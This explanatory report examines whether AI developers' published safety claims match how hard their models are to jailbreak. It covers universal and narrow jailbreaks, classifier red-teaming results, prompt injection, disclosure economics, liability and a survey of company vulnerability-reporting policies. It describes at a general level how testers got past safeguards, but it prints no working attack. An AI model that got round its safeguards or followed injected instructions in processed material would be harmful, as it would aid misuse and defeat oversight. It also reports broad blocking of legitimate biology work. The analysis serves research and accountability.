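# Do AI developers' safety disclosures match the actual security of their models, and what does outside red-teaming add?

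## What developers publish about safety, and what it would mean for it to be accurate

Large language models are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sell access to the public. A model that can help a student learn chemistry could in principle help someone poison people, so the companies add protections and publish accounts of how well these work. Outsiders mostly have to trust those accounts, because the developer owns the model, keeps the test results and decides who else can examine it closely.

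### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and cut the exchange off if it looks dangerous. They also search past conversations for signs of misuse and ban accounts. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, that no single safeguard is perfect, and it relies on the combination.

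All this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. Users can then switch off the outside filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the company cannot repair the downloaded copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing of more than 30 systems, lists such models among the hardest to protect.

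A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing for the Washington think tank CNAS, Ben Hayum distinguishes universal jailbreaks, where one piece of added text unlocks many different requests, from those that work for only one or a few prompts. Jailbreaks of limited reach are usually called narrow. Anthropic adds a milder class, minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that the company blocks out of caution and considers very unlikely to do harm.

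Universal jailbreaks worry developers most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper on filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explains why. One leaked answer is rarely enough, because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many separate steps. That help has to be specific, and it has to be reliable because the novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

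There is less agreement on what counts as "universal". Sharma and colleagues require a method that works on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, defined it as working on "a majority of target queries". The UK institute requires success across a range of malicious requests to one model, while Hayum's definition can span unrelated domains.

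Whether testers found a universal jailbreak depends on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight target questions and reported that no attack on the final system drew answers to all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. They also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five questions answered in at least half that detail. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, reports one such vulnerability and states that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Six out of eight is a majority, so that attack may well count as universal on a literal reading of the paper's own definition, though not under the all-eight test behind the headline claim.

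### The documents

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement referred readers to the system card for the full set of safety tests. A card describes the model on release day, but safeguards keep changing afterwards. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of the launch.

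In a safety framework, a company promises to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and says what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, dates these frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs, and more than a dozen firms followed after signing the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. METR, a research organisation that helped start the practice, lists twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that the latest frameworks were fuller than before but that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

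A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out which flaws a company wants outsiders to report, how to report them, and what rules to follow. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that the policy should cover a broad range of flaws and protect people who follow its rules from legal action. They note that many companies offer little more than an email address.

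Developers publish incident and misuse reports after the events they describe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) cites Google's account of how scammers and state-aligned groups tried to misuse its Gemini model. It also describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other Frontier Model Forum members share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. This sharing may improve security without informing the public.

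Companies also make statements during disputes. Anthropic wrote its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* on the day a US order over a reported jailbreak led it to withdraw the model. Companies issue such statements quickly, with a case to argue, and often before anyone else has seen the evidence.

### Why a model's flaw is not like a software bug

Programmers can often fix a bug in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, and anyone with the old exploit can check that it no longer works. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, signed by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of SQL injection, a flaw nearly 30 years old. It lets text typed into a web page run as a command to the site's database. Programmers can now fix the cause by marking the typed text as data, which the database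 engine will never run as a command, whatever it contains.

David C contrasts it with prompt injection, a technique related to jailbreaking in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to process. A language model has no separate channel for commands and predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, only make it rarer or less damaging.

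Jailbreaks are similarly hard to eliminate. A model or filter learns from examples to tell acceptable requests from dangerous ones, but, as CNAS points out, no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some dangerous requests will be classified as acceptable. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) go further in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, saying that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix.

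The contrast has exceptions. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by patching specific exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. AI products also have ordinary bugs that programmers can fix in the usual way. When one tester of Anthropic's first classifiers seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment error that let a little text through after the filter had flagged it.

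For the rest, the developer hardens the model. A classifier in effect scores each exchange for danger and blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous exchanges through but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that made the system send about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for their research.

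Better engineering can reduce the drawbacks of safeguards. Anthropic's first classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and an added computing cost of about 1% for the second generation. Neither generation made attacks impossible, and the company says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested in the two years to late 2025, but the expert time needed to find one rose from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

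An accurate report on a hardened model states how often attacks succeed, how many hours they take, and who carried them out. Developers cannot truthfully describe such a model as "fixed". After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding work. That figure is useful, but it covers only one technique. The classifier's performance against a reworked version of the same idea would have to be measured separately.

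Deciding when to disclose a flaw is also harder if developers can only harden a model against it rather than fix it. Software security customarily uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. If no fix is in prospect, nobody knows when the delay should end. Longpre and Appel warn that the same flaw often turns up in rival models, so early publication can expose companies that haven't heard about it. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and coordination among more parties. A developer that can't fix a flaw also has commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

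### Who does the testing

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone hostile does. Developers find out about a model's weaknesses through four main routes, which differ a good deal in who controls what the public learns.

| Route | Who tests | When | Usual access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | The developer's own staff | Before and after release | The fullest, including versions without safeguards | The developer |
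| External red-teaming | Paid firms, non-profits, government institutes, individuals | Mostly before release | Whatever the developer grants | Depends on the contract, which may include a non-disclosure agreement |
| Bug bounty | Invited or self-selected outsiders, paid for what they find | During a set period, or continuously | The product or a test version, with safeguards on | Depends on the programme's rules |
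| Unsolicited report | Anyone | Usually after release | The same as any customer's | The finder, at some legal risk |

Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by independence. First-party evaluations are done in house, second-party evaluations are done under contract, and third-party evaluations are done by researchers who have no contract with the developer. Longpre and Appel acknowledge grey areas, and a bounty can be one. For the first test of its classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers were outsiders, but the company picked the questions and wrote the rules.

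People who report flaws without an invitation have the most freedom but the least protection. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and his co-authors note that probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security channels. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers before release. They write that even when FAR.AI reports a problem, developers listen but dispute how severe it is and decide on their own when to fix it.

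### Three tests of accuracy

Disclosures track security when they pass three tests, which concern order, reproducibility and promptness.

Safety disclosures put developers in the right order if those reporting stronger protection also have models that are harder to break when the same outsiders test them all. The comparison has to stay within one kind of misuse, because the UK AI Security Institute has found the same model much harder to break on biological questions than on others.

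A single result is reproducible if an outsider who repeats the reported test on the same version of the model gets about the same answer. This requires the developer to publish details of the test. Longpre and Appel want anyone who reports a flaw to identify the system, record the time, explain how to reproduce the problem and say how often it appears. A developer who claims that a model is secure should provide the same details, along with what counted as success and how skilled the testers were. Some details can't be published responsibly. The UK institute, for example, withholds those of its own high-risk tests to prevent misuse. In such cases, only a tester to whom the developer gives access can repeat the work.

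To be prompt, a developer should report a known flaw while people who depend on the model can still act on the news. It can say that a weakness exists and how serious it is without publishing how to exploit it. Seriousness is in dispute because the industry has no agreed scale for it. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating if it has no near-term remedy.

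A safety disclosure can rank models correctly and still overstate how well each one is protected. Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, run the same 1,000 harmful prompts against their newest models. Alder reports that its safeguards blocked 98% of them, and Birch reports 80%. An outside laboratory repeats the test on the same versions and gets 85% for Alder and 60% for Birch. A customer who only wanted to know which model was better protected would still have chosen correctly. But the companies' figures were 13 and 20 points too high, and with 1,000 prompts, chance might explain a gap of only a few points. Anyone who used Alder's figure to estimate the danger would have expected 20 harmful answers per 1,000 attempts but would face 150.

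A statement can also be true and reproducible but still mislead by omission. Cunningham and colleagues report that, with an intermediate version of their classifiers in place, no single jailbreak got the model to answer all the target questions at a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's. To their credit, they add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Quoting the sentence without the footnote would give readers the false impression that nobody had found one.

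In the earlier paper, Sharma and colleagues reported that more than 3,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak and that refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but these results come from different systems. The human testers attacked an early prototype that refused far more legitimate requests. The low refusal figure comes from a later version, whose resistance the team measured with automated tests. The team discloses this difference, but a summary that gives both numbers together can easily omit it.

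## Why a developer might under-report a flaw it cannot fix

In theory, leaving out bad news should not work for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument, which economists call unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers have models that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for security, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it. If all five keep quiet, customers assume that each model has the average score of 3. This underrates the models that score 4 and 5, so their developers publish. The remaining scores average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too, and then the developer with a 2 does so for the same reason. Customers can then infer that the one developer still silent has a 1.

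If AI companies behaved like this, readers would learn about as much from a gap in a system card as from a bad result. But the argument holds only if customers know that the developer has a result, care about it, notice when it is missing and assume the worst. The developer must also be able to prove the result without any downside beyond the impression it makes.

Safety claims about AI are hard to prove. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, suggest that a firm can make its test results credible by publishing them and having a reputable independent body vouch for them. But AI developers often choose and grade their own tests. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide. "No tester found a universal jailbreak"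 is a pass/fail result, so readers learn that the model passed but not by how much.

Unravelling also depends on customers paying less for a model with weak safeguards, and they may have little reason to. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, the victims are probably strangers to the company that sells it and to its other customers. A firm that buys the same model to write code loses nothing directly, so weak safeguards against poisoners may not lower the price it is willing to pay.

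*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of markets for AI systems, notes that market pressure often fails to make sellers disclose everything. Sellers delay or bury unfavourable facts, or make their products hard to compare. The experiment imitates this with a market where buyers see only partly informative labels. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in model cards, the documents released with a model, and recommends outside audits as one check on this.

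### When nobody knows whether there is a result

A developer may still stay silent about a flaw, even if it has proof and its customers are attentive, when outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to report. The standard model of this goes back to Dye (1985), who asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its later earnings.

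When the model is applied to AI, a developer's security is a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public assigns probability p to the developer having a test result. A developer that has a result can publish it and be believed, but one without a result cannot prove that it has none. Every developer wants the public's estimate of its security to be as high as possible.

A developer with a result therefore publishes if its score is higher than the score the public would assume from silence. Call that assumed score x\*. It is the average score of all the silent developers, who come in two groups. A share 1 − p of developers have no result, and their scores average 1/2. A share p·x\* have a result below x\*, and their scores average x\*/2. Averaging over both groups gives

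x\* = [(1 − p)·(1/2) + p·x\*·(x\*/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x\*]

Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves p·x\*² + 2(1 − p)·x\* − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

x\* = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p = 0.75, the cut-off is exactly 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result, and their average score is 1/2. Another 25 have a result below 1/3 and withhold it, and they average 1/6. The remaining 50 publish. Together, the 50 silent developers average 1/3, as the public assumed.

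| Probability that the developer has a result (p) | Score below which it stays silent (x\*) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

A developer that scored 0.05 benefits from this. At p = 0.75 the public treats it as a 0.33, because it looks the same as a developer that never ran the test. Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as riding on the coattails of the ignorant ones. The ignorant firms are worse off, because the public also treats them as a 0.33 when their true average is 0.5.

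As p rises, developers hide only worse results, and the public thinks less of any developer that says nothing. But the share of developers hiding a result barely changes between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. It drops sharply only when p is close to 1 and people are nearly certain that results exist.

Outside testing can create that near-certainty only if the public knows about it. A one-line notice that a government institute had tested a certain version of a model against a certain kind of misuse would raise p, even without any findings, and a developer that then published nothing would look bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, describes a trade-off. Developers may be more willing to host a review if nothing about it becomes public, but outsiders then cannot judge its scope or quality, and developers face no public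 pressure to act on it.

The model's biggest simplification is its use of a single score. A developer might publish good results for nine kinds of misuse and leave out the tenth, in which case p has to represent the public's belief that the tenth test took place. It is also fairly well known that jailbreaks exist, but outsiders usually lack a figure for how hard they are to find in a particular model and how much harm they allow.

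Dye's original question also concerned information whose disclosure does not affect a firm's future earnings. Disclosing an unfixed jailbreak can reduce a developer's sales and attract attackers, so the developer has reasons to stay silent that Dye's model leaves out.

### Whether people read silence as bad news

The model assumes that the public can work out what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a two-player laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do.

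Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected of receivers, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose everyone knows that the developer has a result, so p = 1 and the standard model predicts full disclosure. If half the public ignores silence and assumes an average score of 0.5, while the other half reasons correctly, developers who care about the average opinion withhold every result in the bottom third. The careful half values a silent developer at 1/6 and the careless half at 1/2, so the average is 1/3, which is the cut-off. If only a quarter of the public is careless, developers still withhold the bottom fifth.

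People playing an abstract game may be less wary than a bank's security team or a government expert. But repeated feedback, which helped in the laboratory, is scarce in AI because customers seldom find out later what a silent developer knew.

### Flaws that take a long time to fix

A flaw is more awkward to disclose when the developer cannot fix it. A developer that has fixed a flaw can announce the problem and the solution together, and may even look diligent, whereas one that cannot fix it has to keep saying that the flaw is still there.

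A simple rule illustrates the difference. Suppose a developer discloses a flaw if

cost of exposure per month × months to a fix < chance of getting caught × loss if caught

A developer that discloses a flaw it hasn't fixed may lose customers and face extra attacks and official attention until the flaw is fixed. A developer that keeps quiet risks a loss if someone else reveals that it knew. As an invented example, disclosure might cost $1 million for each month the flaw stays open, while keeping quiet carries a 30% chance of losing $10 million. The expected loss from keeping quiet is then $3 million, so the developer discloses only flaws that it can fix within three months.

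If the chance of getting caught doubles to 60%, a flaw can last six months before hiding it becomes cheaper than disclosing it. If discovery is certain, the limit is ten months. Disclosing a flaw that will last for the whole year the model is on sale costs $12 million, so a developer that would lose $10 million if caught has a financial reason to hide it even when discovery is certain. At the original 30% chance, the loss would have to exceed $40 million for disclosure to be cheaper.

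A flaw that stays open longer also gives outsiders longer to find it. If the 30% is a monthly chance of discovery instead of a total, the limit moves out to between nine and ten months. A limit remains because the chance of discovery can never exceed 100%, while losses from exposure keep adding up. Those losses might slow as the news gets old, which would favour disclosure. The figures are too rough to predict which flaws a real company would report, but under this rule, flaws with no prospect of a fix are the least likely to be disclosed.

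A legal duty to disclose would change a developer's cost-benefit calculation but not eliminate it. In *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, Dye (2013) assumes that firms weigh costs against benefits even when the law requires disclosure and punishes firms caught withholding information. What a firm discloses then depends partly on the size of the damages and on how the law defines information important enough to report.

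How fixable jailbreaks are is disputed. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree, and say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, many flaws that look hopeless could be fixed quickly. If Google is right, the flaws its argument leaves outside a disclosure programme are the ones that, by the rule above, a company would prefer not to publicise.

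A company can also under-report a flaw by rating it as less serious than it is. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks, so acknowledging a successful universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Developers usually grade the reports themselves. When no patch is coming, a low rating may be the quickest way to close a case.

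### The incentive not to look

A developer that never runs a test has no bad result to hide. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will test and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory.

The simplest case is one where testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller might as well test, since it can hide a bad result. Customers know this, so they don't believe a seller who claims not to have tested. They treat silence as bad news, which pushes sellers to disclose, a process called unravelling. But if the law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, customers can believe a seller who says it did not test, and the seller avoids having to publish a bad result.

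Polinsky and Shavell added a cost of testing that varies from firm to firm. Some firms then don't test, so a firm that finds a flaw can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Firms still test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Numbers from the earlier model illustrate why. At p = 0.5, a developer that tests and publishes only good news can expect an average public rating of 0.59, against 0.41 if it doesn't test, a gain of 0.17. If it must publish everything, its expected rating is 0.5 whether or not it tests, so any testing cost is enough to deter it.

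In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a firm gains a little from testing even when disclosure is mandatory, because knowing the risk lets it set a better price. But the firm gains less than society does, exactly half as much when demand is linear, so it skips some tests that would be worth doing for society.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. A mandatory rule makes firms reveal the bad results they have, while a voluntary one gives them more reason to run tests at all. Regulators could require the tests as well, but they have limited knowledge of what to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell cite American bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier. A rule for AI models could easily have a similar gap, requiring thorough tests for one kind of misuse and none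 for another.

A duty to publish results can be enforced only if somebody can find out whether results exist. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out, since it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath, and that a private auditor cannot.

These models omit one of the better reasons to test, to make the product safer. A developer that finds a weakness early can retrain its model or adjust a filter before launch. That motive is strong for ordinary bugs but weaker for flaws that nobody knows how to remove. Even then, testing may help, because the developer could limit access or hold back a feature. But those responses cost revenue, and a company under pressure to launch may prefer not to know about the flaw.

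### Liability and the paper trail

A written record of a flaw can also become evidence in court. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains the problem under American negligence law, which makes a company pay for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often excuse a company that could not have foreseen a third party's misuse, but an internal memo describing that misuse would make the defence harder to sustain. Fear of liability could therefore discourage companies from investigating risks properly or writing down what they find.

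Whether a flaw can be fixed also affects the legal risk of documenting it. Records showing that engineers found and fixed a weakness are evidence of care, but if the company launched without fixing it, those records would help a plaintiff. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that plaintiffs may also use a company's internal AI policies and aspirational public statements to argue that it fell short of its own standards. It advises companies to write realistic policies and follow them.

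Gleave and Barton-Cooper also suggest that liability gives companies a reason to leave outsiders' jailbreak reports unanswered. As a sign that developers think about liability, they mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill after public criticism. The episode suggests that OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company ignored a report or avoided writing one. If someone did avoid writing a report, evidence of it would be hard to find.

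However, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses examples from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues' account of the law offers some support, because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers test for a danger and record the results, a developer that keeps no records would have to explain why. The strength of this argument depends largely on how firmly those customs are established. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, there was little if any case law on the developers of general-purpose models.

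They propose several legal remedies. Legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, specify that doing so counts as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a damning memo matters much less because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms may then want to publish bad news if it prompts customers to take precautions that reduce the harm the firm has to pay for. This incentive weakens for the worst disasters, where damages could exceed what the company can pay.

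Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested another remedy, which is to give companies some legal protection (a "safe harbour") when they report risks early. The protection would have to be narrow enough that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a flaw just by reporting it.

### Why developers may speak up anyway

Silence is not always the profitable choice. Outsiders keep attacking these models, and the same flaw often affects several companies' products, so a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model should expect a rival or an academic to find it too. In the rule above, this raises the chance of getting caught. The deterrent is imperfect, because a rival with the same weakness has its own reasons to say nothing.

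*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) formally models how journalists expose AI developers' safety choices. In each round, a user decides whether to adopt a product from a developer that has chosen whether to pay extra to make it safe. Journalists who investigate thoroughly have some probability of identifying that choice correctly, and they tell users what they find. The model covers whether companies build safely rather than whether they admit flaws, but both decisions depend on how often outsiders get the facts right.

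A reputation for candour is also valuable, because readers who have seen a company report its failures have more reason to believe its successes. Cunningham and colleagues gained some credibility with their footnote on the intermediate classifiers, but Anthropic had a better version to announce by then, so the admission was unlikely to do the company much harm. Disclosing an unfixed flaw in a product on sale would be stronger evidence of candour.

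Penalties for false statements help in a more limited way. They make published claims more believable, which the theory of unravelling requires, but they apply more readily to lies than to silence. A company that fears them may say less, or switch to claims narrow enough to be safe.

Theory doesn't always predict that firms will hide bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a general model of corporate disclosure, finds that unpredictable disclosure costs can lead firms to disclose unfavourable news systematically, the opposite of the pattern in Dye's model. AI developers may well face such costs, since one admission can pass unnoticed while another prompts government intervention. Whether the result applies to them is an empirical question.

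### When secrecy protects the public

A developer may also have an honest reason to keep quiet. Publishing the details of a jailbreak that still works helps anyone who wants to use it. If the flaw has no patch, those details can stay dangerous for as long as the model is in use.

Security specialists have argued for decades about how much to reveal, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes the question as far from settled. It also notes that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a request protects the public or the company. A developer with an embarrassing result can cite security and look just like one with a dangerous result, much as firms that stay silent in Dye's model look like firms that never tested.

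Developers have a much stronger case for keeping an attack method secret than for withholding notice that a weakness exists. Even a notice can sometimes help attackers, particularly if it narrows down where to search, so a short delay may be reasonable. A severity rating for a broad class of misuse seems less likely to help an attacker who already assumes that every model has jailbreaks.

Participants at the workshop on risk modelling favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving the details for trusted technical bodies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research, from full publication to a bare notice. At one level, researchers give the details only to vetted outsiders who can repeat the work. At the most restrictive level, they register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk falls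 or a mitigation exists. If nobody can fix a flaw, its details may never be released. Even so, a developer that followed this practice would have put the flaw's existence on record, and outsiders could later ask whether the reason for secrecy still held.

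## What reviews of published policies and safety reports have found

The easiest way to check what AI companies disclose is to read their published policies and reports. Researchers draw up a list of questions and record which ones each company has answered. Other people can repeat the work because the documents are public, and they can use archived web pages to see what a company has changed.

Reviews of published documents can establish whether a company has a policy, what the policy covers and when it changed, but not whether the company's claims are true, what it does in private or how hard its models are to break. They can still be used to rank companies by what they publish, and comparing that ranking with measurements of model security would test whether the best-documented models are also the best protected. It also matters whether a company has a way to receive reports, because without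 one it is unlikely to hear about outsiders' findings promptly, let alone publish them.

### Which flaws companies accept reports of

In the largest of these reviews, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for vulnerability disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They drew the companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample includes makers of coding assistants and data-analysis platforms as well as developers of large models. For each company, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web and a standard file that many websites use to publish security contacts.

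Of the companies reviewed, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

Model developers did better than the industry as a whole. About half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. The headline figures therefore reflect the few companies that publish system cards less than the many other AI companies.

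Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports of AI flaws and explain what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI, keep AI issues out of the main programme but take reports through a separate, unpaid channel.
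- **Silent (115 companies).** These have a policy or a contact address but have not updated it to cover AI flaws. For 49 of them, the bounty platform they use has added AI categories to its own report form, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the company will accept it.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** Seven of these explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 are the companies with no channel.

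"Restrictive" is a harsh label for the last group, since Piao and colleagues suggest that many companies without a channel may be young firms that haven't set up formal security processes. Companies may also fix AI flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had still patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

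The figures for particular flaws are based on much smaller numbers. They cover jailbreaking, prompt injection, model extraction (copying a model or its inner workings by querying it) and hallucination (presenting false statements as fact).

| Flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
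| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the policies that mention the flaw, not of all 264 companies. Of the 11 companies whose policies mention jailbreaks, three expressly accepted reports of them. That is 27% of the 11 but about 1% of the full sample, and one more acceptance would have raised the 27% to 36%. Piao and colleagues give the hallucination figure as both 14% and 17%, but one acceptance in seven mentions is 14%.

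Companies that mention AI flaws tend to have fuller policies in other respects. Two-thirds offer some form of safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of other companies. Only 33 bounty programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for ordinary ones, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

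### Whether companies exclude the flaws they cannot fix

If companies avoid drawing attention to flaws they can't fix, we would expect those to be the flaws missing from their policies. Jailbreaking seems to fit this pattern. Google says it excludes jailbreaking because fully preventing it "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI says it does so because problems with a model's safety are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

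However, Piao and colleagues found that only two companies gave the lack of a patch as a reason for excluding an AI flaw. Eight said the flaw had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and four that the risk was low. Most of the companies did not cite difficulty of repair, but some of their reasons overlap with it. A flaw that appears on only some attempts is hard to patch, and so is one that comes from the way the model normally works.

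David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, yet ten of the 14 companies that mention it accept reports of it.

When companies decide which flaws to pay people to report, who gets hurt may matter more than whether the flaw can be fixed. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal a customer's data. Model extraction takes the company's own intellectual property, which Google gives as a reason for caring about it. Google says a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of the software, but the user may go on to harm other people, and a company has less commercial reason to pay for reports about harm to them.

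There are too few policies to separate these explanations properly, and a company's stated reason may not be its real one. A company that believes jailbreaks are hard to fix also doesn't have to exclude them. Anthropic expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in its safeguards, on the view that they will improve with time and attention.

A company can also leave a flaw out of its bug bounty without hiding it. Google has a dedicated channel for reports of abuse risks, and OpenAI takes safety reports outside its security programme. But a company that accepts no reports of a flaw will probably receive fewer of them, and outsiders will find it harder to prove later that the company knew about it.

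### How the policies compare with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that journalists, researchers and users submit. They linked 320 of the 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024 to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these and misinformation for 15%. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content.

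The mismatch reflects less badly on companies than it might seem. Journalists notice a chatbot's offensive remark more readily than a technical flaw that a company quietly repairs, so the database probably overrepresents offensive remarks. Rewarding outsiders for reporting each false or offensive answer might also do little to reduce the number of such answers. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track these problems separately from their security programmes and share enough data for others to study the harm.

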